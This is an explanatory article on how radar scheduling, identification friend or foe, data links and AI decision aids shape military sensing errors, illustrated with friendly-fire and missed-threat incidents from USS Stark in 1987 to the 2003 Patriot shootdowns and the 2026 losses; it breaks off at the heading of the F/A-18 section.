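# How the risk of losing lives and aircraft shapes AI decision aids for military sensing

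## What does sensor management decide, and how can a mistake cost an aircraft?

Sensor management means deciding what a limited set of sensors should look at, when, and in which mode. On a warship or combat aircraft, those sensors are mainly radars, along with cameras, receivers that pick up other people's transmissions, and radio sets used to identify friendly forces. A crew can make these choices by hand, but on modern equipment software makes many of them, and other software helps the crew interpret the sensor data. A decision aid is a program that filters, ranks, classifies or recommends while a person keeps at least formal authority over the action. Armed forces used such aids for decades before the aids included machine learning. Someone eventually fires a weapon or holds fire based on the results, so an error at any stage can lead to deaths.

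*Operational Value of Information* (Langheim, 2024), a German engineering thesis on fighter sensors, sorts the decisions into five levels. The top level, mission planning, sets the sensors' tasks, how important each one is, and how well they must do it. The lower levels are, in order, placing the sensors, dividing the tasks among them, scheduling each sensor, and choosing the settings of each radar pulse. Placement matters more when the sensors can fly. *Multisensor Management Algorithm for Airborne Sensors Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kim and Bang, 2018) treats each drone in a group as one sensor and computes when to launch another, where to put it, and how to steer the ones already in the air. For a single aircraft with a single radar, time is the scarce resource.

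### The time budget

A radar sends out radio pulses and listens for echoes. To tell a faint echo from noise it has to keep its beam on one patch of sky for a while (the dwell), and time spent there is time not spent elsewhere. Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*, write the budget as a subtraction. Their simulated radar works in cycles of 2.5 seconds. Each object already under track takes a slice of the cycle, and scanning for new objects gets the remainder:

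scanning time = 2.5 s − (dwell on object 1 + dwell on object 2 + …)

Langheim gives the example of a radar that alternates between tracking object A and searching part of the sky, and must now track object B as well. The radar can observe A half as often, which halves the accuracy of A's track and makes losing A more likely. Or it can spend less time searching, which lowers the chance of detecting anything new. It could also divide its time in many other ways, and the best choice depends on what the crew is trying to achieve.

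Distant objects take up more of a radar's limited time. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of range, so an object twice as far away needs sixteen times the dwell for the same signal. Stealthy aircraft also need more dwell. Langheim lists a radar cross-section (the size an object appears to have on radar) of 1.2 square metres for an F-16 fighter and 0.0001 square metres for the stealthy F-22. At the same range, a radar would need 12,000 times the dwell to detect the F-22 as well as the F-16. With the same dwell, the F-22 would have to be about ten times closer.

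Searching with radar can also reveal an aircraft's presence. The radar's energy has to travel out and back, but a receiver aboard the other aircraft only has to catch it on the way out, where its strength falls with the square of range. *From Radar to EW*, a US Air Force Academy course reading by USAFA ECE, gives the example of a stealth bomber that a hostile radar detects at tens of kilometres, while the bomber's warning receiver can detect that radar out to the radio horizon, a few hundred kilometres away at altitude. A fighter that searches with its radar can likewise reveal itself to aircraft it has not yet detected. Crews therefore sometimes keep the radar off, a practice known as emission control, and accept that they will see less.

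### One contact, from search to action

Suppose an unknown aircraft enters the area. The first possible failure is that the radar does not scan that part of the sky in time. Later steps cannot correct this, because they all depend on what the search finds.

If the beam reaches the aircraft, the receiver compares the signal it picks up with a threshold and counts anything stronger as a detection. Random noise sometimes crosses the threshold, and echoes from real aircraft are sometimes too weak to cross it. Raising the threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common. Radar engineers call noise that crosses the threshold a "false alarm", but "false detection" is clearer here because "false alarm" has another meaning later.

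Software next tries to join detections into a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. It predicts where each known object should be by now, matches new detections to those predictions, and corrects the estimates. It starts new tracks from detections that match nothing and drops tracks that have gone too long without an update. To keep noise off the screen, many systems wait for repeated detections before starting a track, which delays the display of real objects. Lu and colleagues require detections in three of four consecutive scans. Their radar can also hold only five tracks, so a sixth object must wait until one of those tracks ends. When two aircraft fly close together or cross, the software may match one aircraft's echoes to the other's track and so give it the other's label.

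Sometimes the software builds no track for an echo that is clearly visible on the screen. Naval Air Training Command's *Advanced E-2 Naval Flight Officer Training System Airborne Early Warning* (2023), a manual for crews of the US Navy's carrier-based radar aircraft, teaches students to build one by hand. The operator marks the echo, marks it again after 36 seconds, one minute and three minutes, works out course and speed from the distances between the marks, and types in a track. This track receives no sensor data, so if the tracked aircraft turns, the symbol continues straight ahead until the operator notices. An operator who has zoomed in to build one track also cannot easily watch the others.

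Identification means labelling the track as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. The evidence includes replies to radio challenges, the contact's flight path and its own transmissions. Warning receivers identify a radar by comparing its pulses with a stored library of known types, as USAFA ECE's *Electromagnetic Support* explains, so they have no correct match for a radar that is missing from the library. A silent receiver is weak evidence of safety, because the other side may be holding back its transmissions, or its missile may home on heat and emit nothing.

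Threat ranking puts the labelled tracks in order of danger, so a wrong label spoils the order. The order also affects the search. When Lu and colleagues gave more weight to objects near a protected site, their software spent longer on those objects and had less time left for scanning. A harmless contact ranked near the top can therefore take up sensor time that would have found a dangerous one.

Software or a person then makes a recommendation. In the Navy's training scheme, the E-2 operator reports a track number, a short coded description, an evaluation and an intended action to the fleet's air defence commander, who designates the track unknown, neutral, suspect or hostile. The operator may not call a group hostile until told to. The commander provides a second judgement, but bases it mostly on a summary. That summary can easily omit doubts about a patchy track or a poor match, and the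 commander may then act on a label that seems more certain than the evidence justifies.

A sensing mistake can result in a miss or a false alarm. A miss is a real threat that the system fails to detect or that somebody labels harmless. A false alarm is a harmless or friendly object labeled as a threat, and acting on one can lead to friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own side. On 4 December 2026, a US aircraft shot down a US F-16 near Iran, and the pilot ejected. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the military blamed the loss on "incorrect targeting" and that the Pentagon would not call it friendly fire. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) uses the term and attributes that description to US Central Command.

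### Telling friends from strangers

The main tool against that kind of error is identification friend or foe (IFF). A radio set sends an encrypted challenge, and a friendly transponder replies if it is working and has the right key. The operator sees the reply alongside the radar echo.

A valid IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or hold the wrong code, and a light civil aircraft may not carry one. A fault in the interrogator can also make every friendly aircraft appear silent at once. Some crews have had reason to switch IFF off. In the Second World War, the British built a transmitter that triggered the IFF sets of German aircraft so that British fighters could home in on the replies, and the Germans used IFF less once they understood this. How much weight to give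 silence depends partly on the base rate, the share of all contacts that are hostile.

Data links supply a second source of information. Link 16, which Langheim calls the most commonly used, is a radio network over which ships and aircraft exchange tracks and report their own positions. A fighter with its radar off can display tracks from a ship or an E-2. The network carries up to 238 kilobits per second, which is slow by civilian standards but enough for tracks because they are small messages. The link also spreads errors. An E-2 operator who builds a track by hand also reports it over the link, so if the tracked aircraft turns, everyone on the network may see it in the wrong place. Several displays may therefore agree only because they show data from the same sensor.

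Link 16 and IFF were both unreliable aboard the US cruiser USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea in December 2024. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes regular Link 16 outages and a series of IFF faults that the strike group had left essentially unaddressed. On 22 December a new watch took over without knowing of the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025), and F/A-18 jets returning to their carrier appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage shortly before, while a helicopter landed, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the ship identified one of the jets as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement and shot it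 down. Its two crew members ejected, and rescuers pulled them from the water. A missile fired at a second jet deactivated before impact. The Washington Times also mentions "multiple data points" that should have marked the aircraft as friendly, so the missing IFF reply was not the only evidence available.

### A fighter and two groups

The chain can fail even when all the equipment works. Suppose a fighter's radar is tracking one group of aircraft, A, while a second group, B, approaches from another direction. With its full search time, the radar would detect an aircraft in group B on 90 per cent of scans at a range of 100 kilometres. To track A more precisely, the crew or the software takes time from the search, which halves the dwell time of each search beam.

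Half the dwell gives half the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Langheim quotes a standard approximation for the effect on detection:

P(detection) ≈ ½ · erfc( √(−ln P(false)) − √(SNR + ½) )

P(false) is the chance that noise alone crosses the threshold, and erfc, the complementary error function, measures the tail of a bell curve. With P(false) at one in a thousand, halving the dwell cuts the chance of detecting the aircraft on a given scan from 90 to about 46 per cent. A track requires three detections in four scans, so if the scans are independent, the chance of a track falls further, from about 95 to about 25 per cent. At half dwell, Group B has to come in to 84 kilometres before these chances return to their full-dwell levels. At a closing speed of 600 metres a second, that delays the track by nearly half a minute.

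If B is hostile, the delay counts as a miss until it ends, and B may use that time to fire first. If B is friendly, the same delay can end in a false alarm. B is already close and approaching when it appears, and its track is only a few detections old. If B doesn't answer the first IFF challenge, the crew may have no time to try again or call on the radio, and may label it hostile. Looking at A less often is also risky. The estimate of A's position becomes less certain between looks, and if a friendly aircraft crosses A's path, the tracker may attach the friend's echoes to a track already labelled hostile.

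### Schedulers, labellers and recommenders

The term AI covers several kinds of program in this chain, and their errors reach the crew in different forms. A scheduler allots the sensor's time, and its mistakes are hard to notice because the crew sees only an empty piece of screen or a slightly outdated track. Labelling software attaches an identity to a track, and a wrong label looks just like a right one. Software that recommends an action is closest to the decision to fire, and errors from the other two carry into its recommendations. A single product can contain all three.

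Much of this work has long followed fixed rules. Engineers wrote the procedures in advance for setting detection thresholds, tracking targets and matching radar pulses against a library. Some schedulers have used if-then rules that copy an expert's judgement, or fuzzy logic, which replaces yes and no with degrees. Others calculate ahead, using assumed statistics for measurement errors and target manoeuvres. *Learning-Based Resource Management in Integrated Sensing and Communication Systems* (2025) argues that such methods may perform poorly when conditions change quickly, and favours programs that learn.

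The scheduler is one place where machine learning is now used. Lu and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries allocations in simulation and adjusts towards those that score well. Their better version took 6 seconds on average to start tracking a new object, compared with 10.5 to 20.3 seconds for three conventional methods. Most of the gap arose because the network could change the share of time spent scanning from cycle to cycle, while the conventional methods kept it fixed whenever there was something to track. The network tracked objects about as accurately as the best conventional method. The simulated objects moved at 0.5 to 2 metres a second, roughly walking pace, so these results are weak evidence of how much time the network would save with fast jets.

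Neural networks can label objects as well as schedule sensors, since the techniques that sort photographs can also sort images from a sensor's camera or radar returns. A scheduling network can train in a simulator that records where every object is, but a labelling network has to learn what enemies and friends look like from examples that may not resemble the next war. Good results at scheduling a radar's time are no evidence that a network can tell enemies from friends.

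## What has happened when military sensing failed?

In most of the well-documented disasters, sensors detected the aircraft in time, but the people watching it misjudged what it was or what it would do next. Investigators have reconstructed some of these cases almost minute by minute. Accounts of the 2026 losses still rely on short official statements and unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence.

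### Threats that got through

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the US frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 of the crew died. Iraq was at war with Iran but on fairly good terms with the United States, and the ship was well outside the war zones that Iraq and Iran had declared. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp ran the formal investigation, and the Department of the Navy (2018) released a censored copy of the report.

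Sharp found that once the ship's radar had picked up the Mirage, the crew in the combat information centre, the room where they watch the sensors and control the weapons, tracked it continuously. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a US radar aircraft had reported the Mirage about an hour before the attack, and Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, knew of it when it was still some 200 nautical miles away. At 20:55 Brindel asked why the ship's own radar showed nothing. The operators switched the radar to its 80-mile setting and saw the jet three minutes later, at 70 miles.

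At 21:02 the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defence during that watch, learned that the jet would pass within four nautical miles. In the same minute the jet's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A radar operator then asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and the officer said to wait. At 21:05 the Mirage turned towards Stark from 32.5 nautical miles away. The officer noticed the turn at 21:07, the same minute the aircraft fired its first missile. The ship sent its first radio warning at 21:08, while the pilot was firing the second missile. The first missile hit at 21:09.

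The watch had assumed that the jet would fly by harmlessly. Sharp found that they had organised themselves to collect data for a report they would have to file afterwards. Until 17 May, the same assumption would have been right every time. In the previous nine months, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions and struck 40 ships, none of them US warships, though they passed over American warships every day. Controllers on the radar aircraft called the Iraqi aircraft "strike support general" rather than "hostile".

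That record was a poor guide to what the crew should do, because a single exception could kill dozens of people and the precautions took little effort. Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz but never turned towards it. The destroyer's crew radioed the pilot at 39 miles, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys.

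Few of Stark's defences were ready. The weapons control officer's post was empty when the attack run began, and the technician for the fire control radar and the close-in gun had left on personal business. The equipment for automatically building tracks from the air-search radar was out of order. One operator had switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because, he said later, it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. It is unclear whether the alarm would have sounded that night. Neither operator of the warning receiver saw a missile symbol on the screen, and the receiver's library of known signals may have been faulty or out of date.

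Brindel, whom the Navy relieved of command, blamed the equipment. In a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he admitted deficiencies in the watch but wrote that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". Sharp had concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Navy trials three days before the attack lend Brindel some support. The defenders, including a ship of Stark's class, at times lost track of simulated Exocets. Stark's sensors may therefore have failed to show the missiles, but they showed the aircraft for nine minutes before it fired.

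The evidence is thinner for the attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border. On 28 January 2024, a one-way attack drone struck its living quarters, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40 people. Unnamed US officials first told reporters that the defenders had confused the drone with an American one due back at about the same time. Officials also suggested that it had flown too low for the base's sensors to detect. If the defenders saw the drone and thought it was theirs, they needed better identification, and a more sensitive radar might not have helped. But software for identifying aircraft could not have helped if the drone flew too low for the radar to detect. Both explanations come from early briefings, which don't establish whether anyone saw the drone in time.

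### Friends and airliners taken for enemies

On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months after the attack on Stark, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser carried Aegis, an automated combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. It was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used.

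Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had the ship's data tapes, so his team could compare the information in the system with what people in the control room thought was happening.

| | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, past 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Accelerating |
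| IFF reply | A civil code | A military code, which the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An IFF operator sets the range from which the equipment accepts replies, and this operator appears to have left it on the airfield while the airliner flew away, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. Another crew member had looked in an airline timetable and missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the contact might be a threat. Radio warnings brought no response, but many went out on a military frequency that an airliner cannot receive.

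Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought that some of the crew, after hearing "F-14", unconsciously distorted later information to fit, which he called "scenario fulfillment". The equipment may have contributed more than he allowed. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to read successive altitudes from a small display and compare them under fire. Some later analysts also attribute the false report of a descent to a change of track number. The network had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for a distant US aircraft, which was descending. If they are right, a crew member who typed in the old number would have received accurate data about the US aircraft instead of the airliner.

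On 19 August 1988, the Secretary of Defense approved the findings as amended by senior officers, according to his memorandum in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). A second copy of the file includes another memorandum, in which he ordered an administrative censure withdrawn.

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft were enforcing or supporting the same no-fly zone. An E-3 radar aircraft was overhead to control the traffic, and its crew's displays had earlier shown the helicopters as friendly. When the F-15 leader reported a radar contact, a controller on the E-3 answered that the area was clear.

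The fighters' IFF check failed because nobody had told the Army crews to change their code on entering the zone, so they were still using the one for flights outside it. A separate encrypted check gave the leader a brief friendly reply and then nothing. Both pilots flew past for a look, but they already had a hostile label in mind, so the visual check was less independent than it seemed. The leader mistook the helicopters, whose external fuel tanks changed their outline, for the Soviet-built Hinds that Iraq flew. The wingman radioed that he had seen two aircraft, and the leader heard this as agreement about the type. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, cites the case as proof that pilots can misidentify an aircraft even after looking at it.

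An Iranian air defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, shortly after take-off on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the unit's own equipment gave it false information because the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it with north. The error was a little over 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport looked like an object flying towards the city. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without permission.

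That account comes from the state whose forces fired, and Ukraine and Canada criticised it as incomplete. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but held Iran's authorities responsible for the conditions that led to it. If the alignment error is real, the case differs from Vincennes, where data in the ship's system contradicted what the crew believed and somebody could have pointed that out. An operator in Tehran who trusted the display would have seen a consistent but false picture, and would have needed a second source to notice the error, such as the civil air traffic controllers who knew where the flight was.

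### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Red Sea incident of 22 December 2024 involved both a false picture and neglected evidence. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier group, which was fighting the Houthis, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, according to investigators quoted by The War Zone. It had rejoined the group about three days before the incident and had taken no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that preceded the shooting.

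According to Marine Corps Times, the responsible commander had not fully approved the air defence briefing for that evening, and it did not reach every unit. Link 16 was down for about three hours. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Navy had expected, so commanders switched some strike jets to hunting drones and missiles. The ship's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he had called his superiors to raise concerns.

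By the time the jets were coming home, the ship had lost several ways of recognising them:

- Besides the Link 16 outages, the investigators listed a fault in the messages by which friendly aircraft report their own position and identity.
- The IFF equipment at times showed old replies, failed to show replies in its newest encrypted mode, and did not match replies to the tracks on a network that combines several ships' radar data.
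- The main radar had returned to full coverage only shortly before the engagement, after the helicopter landing.
- The E-2D radar aircraft overhead, which could have given a second opinion, had radar trouble of its own.

Investigators wrote that the watch had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, which made a missing reply seem like strong evidence of a missile. If a working IFF set got replies from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft and never from a missile (these figures are invented), silence would be fifty times as likely from a missile as from a friend, and should multiply the odds of a missile by fifty. A broken set gets no reply from either, so silence should leave the odds unchanged. The watch treated the silence as if the set were working, when it was not. They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, which seemed to rule out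 the most likely explanation for a new contact near the carrier.

Early on 22 December local time (between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time on the 21st), Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two jets returning over the Red Sea. The crew of the first, an F/A-18F serving as a tanker, watched the launch and thought the target was a drone. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The pilot of the second jet, which had recently refuelled from the first, lit the afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. The motor of the missile fired at them burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

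Signs of the mistake appeared while it was happening. The strike group's legal officer saw friendly symbols on a track that the crew had called an anti-ship missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer leading the watch for the strike group gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report. According to The War Zone, people on Gettysburg also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

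Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him. They accepted that equipment faults and other people's decisions had constrained him, and that he had "low situational awareness" which his team could not help him regain. But they held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the training. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes the verdict on his decision as "neither reasonable nor prudent"; The War Zone's version has "responsible" instead of "reasonable". The Navy had relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. Investigators also faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping quiet about concerns, and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

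The public summary gives a narrower explanation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when something looks wrong. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and another said that the service had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. Blaming the captain may be fair, but replacing him with a better one would not have fixed the IFF. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk the combination of poor equipment and limited proficiency had created across the group.

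### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Within hours, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) added that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and the cause was under investigation.

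More detailed accounts rely on anonymous sources. Early rumours blamed a Patriot missile battery. The Wall Street Journal then attributed all three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, citing three people familiar with initial reports. TWZ said in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three...* that it could not independently confirm this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* gives a similar account from its own unnamed sources, and reports that nobody had established whether the American jets had their IFF on. Iranian drones had killed six US soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so the defenders had good reason to be nervous.

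A video that emerged later appears to show a Kuwaiti jet and an F-15E close together. Newdick thinks it is genuine, but nobody has authenticated it. If the fighters were that close, it is hard to see how a pilot mistook three F-15Es for Iranian aircraft. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have convinced the Kuwaiti pilot that the jets were hostile, but he found even this barely plausible. The former F/A-18 pilot also described how the jet's automation works in a close fight. The radar forms a track almost at once, and the weapon system points a heat-seeking missile at it. The display then shows a "SHOOT" cue if the missile can reach the target, but the cue does not indicate whose aircraft it is.

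*U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) is the Congressional Research Service's list for Congress of aircraft lost or damaged in the war. As of 5 October, it still recorded the three F-15Es as destroyed by friendly fire and gave no cause for the friendly fire.

Less is known about a more recent case, in which another US aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" in a preliminary assessment, and a full investigation is under way (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to merchant ships and US forces, but did not say what type of aircraft was responsible. Iran's armed forces said it was another F-16, while Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency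 gave a different account. It is unclear whether anything hit the jet before the pilot ejected (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

No official finding attributes either loss to AI. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences in its March statement and another US aircraft in its December statement, but neither statement explains how the mistake happened. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) makes the connection in its headline but offers no evidence that an AI system was involved. Its author leaned towards a Patriot battery as the cause, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources had already said on 3 March that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The investigations could still find that software contributed, but counting these cases as failures of AI is guesswork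 for now.

### One error against the other

| Case | Error | Lives lost | Aircraft lost | What the operators lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Miss | 37 | 0 | Readiness for an attack by a jet they were tracking |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | False alarm | 290 | 1 | A clear display of climb or descent; a correct IFF match |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | False alarm | 26 | 2 | The right IFF code; word from the E-3 that friends were there |
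| Flight 752, 2020 | False alarm | 176 | 1 | A true heading; contact with the command centre |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Miss | 3 | 0 | Detection or identification in time (early accounts conflict) |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | False alarm | 0 | 1 | Working IFF and Link 16, and knowledge that they were faulty |
| Kuwait, 2026 | False alarm | 0 | 3 | Not established |
| Hormuz, 2026 | False alarm (preliminary) | 0 | 1 | Not established |

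The number of deaths is a poor measure of how badly the sensing failed, because similar mistakes can destroy one aircraft without killing anyone or kill several hundred people, depending on which aircraft is there. All nine people aboard the five fighters lost in the last three cases ejected and survived. The airliners and helicopters had no ejection seats.

Stark and Vincennes show how guarding against one error can encourage the opposite one. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, commanders in the Gulf before May 1987 worried about mines and political embarrassment, and particularly wanted to avoid firing rashly at a friendly Iraqi aircraft. That caution may have slowed Stark's crew. After 37 people died on Stark, US commanders revised the rules of engagement to stress that a captain need not wait for the first hit. The captain of Vincennes had those rules, and Stark as a recent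 example of the danger of waiting, when he had four minutes to decide whether to fire. He also had false reports of a diving fighter, so the first disaster does not by itself explain the second.

Most of the other false alarms also happened when the defenders were expecting an attack or had just come under one. The same was true in 2003, when US Patriot batteries guarding against Iraqi missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The Black Hawks are the exception, since the no-fly zone was quiet that morning. On the Stark, by contrast, too many false warnings led an operator to silence an alarm that helped protect against real threats.

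If the evidence stays the same, making a crew or a program quicker to call something hostile will prevent some misses but add some false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both. In Tehran, a correctly aligned launcher would have made both airliners and real attackers easier to recognise. If the watch on Gettysburg had known that its IFF was faulty, it would have had reason to check by radio, and it could still have fired just as quickly at a contact it had confirmed as a missile.

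These cases cannot show how often such errors happen, because they were selected for having gone terribly wrong. Navies seldom publish an inquiry into a crew that correctly held fire, and the public knows about the third Super Hornet only because Gettysburg fired at the other two. Coontz's careful handling of a Mirage likewise drew notice only after the Stark incident. Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing the official term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone searching US records for such cases will need both terms.

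The public accounts of these cases do not give the numbers needed to calculate error rates. A false-alarm rate requires the number of times a defender looked at a friendly aircraft and had to decide what it was, and a miss rate requires the number of real threats that came within reach of the sensors. The Congressional Research Service counted 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in the war with Iran by early October, including the three F-15Es over Kuwait, but these figures give only a share of losses. Central Command's figure of 2,000 strikes in the first days of the war counts attacks on targets and leaves out defenders' decisions about friendly aircraft.

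## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003?

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The invasion is better documented than most such cases, and the records include a rough count of how many enemies and friends the crews faced.

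The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the missile defence a substantial success. Data from other sensors confirmed eight of the nine interceptions, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles hurt anyone on the coalition side. Crews did not fire at six more Iraqi missiles because of where they would land, a US spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

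### Two ways to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where a small crew watches the screens. Its computer tracks objects in the air and labels them based partly on how they move and partly on whether they answer identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

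*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with the system, much of it as an Army psychologist. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

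That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army came out of the war with great faith in the automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on it, but says the warning had no effect.

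### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London), a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the main public account. It summarises an RAF inquiry that had access to US witness statements.

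The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, coming straight at the crew. They challenged the track by IFF, got no answer and fired. The computer's criteria for such missiles covered types from around the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The criteria already included a missing IFF reply, so the crew's own IFF check added little new evidence.

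The aircraft sent no IFF reply because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), treats Mode 1 as a second check that the crew should have had. But Mode 1 might not have helped, because a power failure that shut down the whole transponder would have stopped Mode 1 replies too.

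A shared air picture had a better chance of saving the Tornado, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The RAF inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The British summary does not name the firing mode, but it attributes the launch to the crew. US Central Command does too, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports its finding of "perceived self-defense". On that evidence, the crew decided to fire based on a wrong label for the aircraft.

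The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the RAF inquiry. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, but the inquiry was closer to the evidence. The operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, according to FlightGlobal (2004). If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its label for the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed, but if the label had been right, they could have been killed while waiting.

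The inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published heights and speeds, although early press reports said it had missed a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. It also found that those procedures did not account for the Patriot batteries. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, while a British coroner later called the navigator's death "entirely avoidable" (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*, 2006). Both findings can be true because the crew followed rules that allowed them to shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

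### The F/A-18

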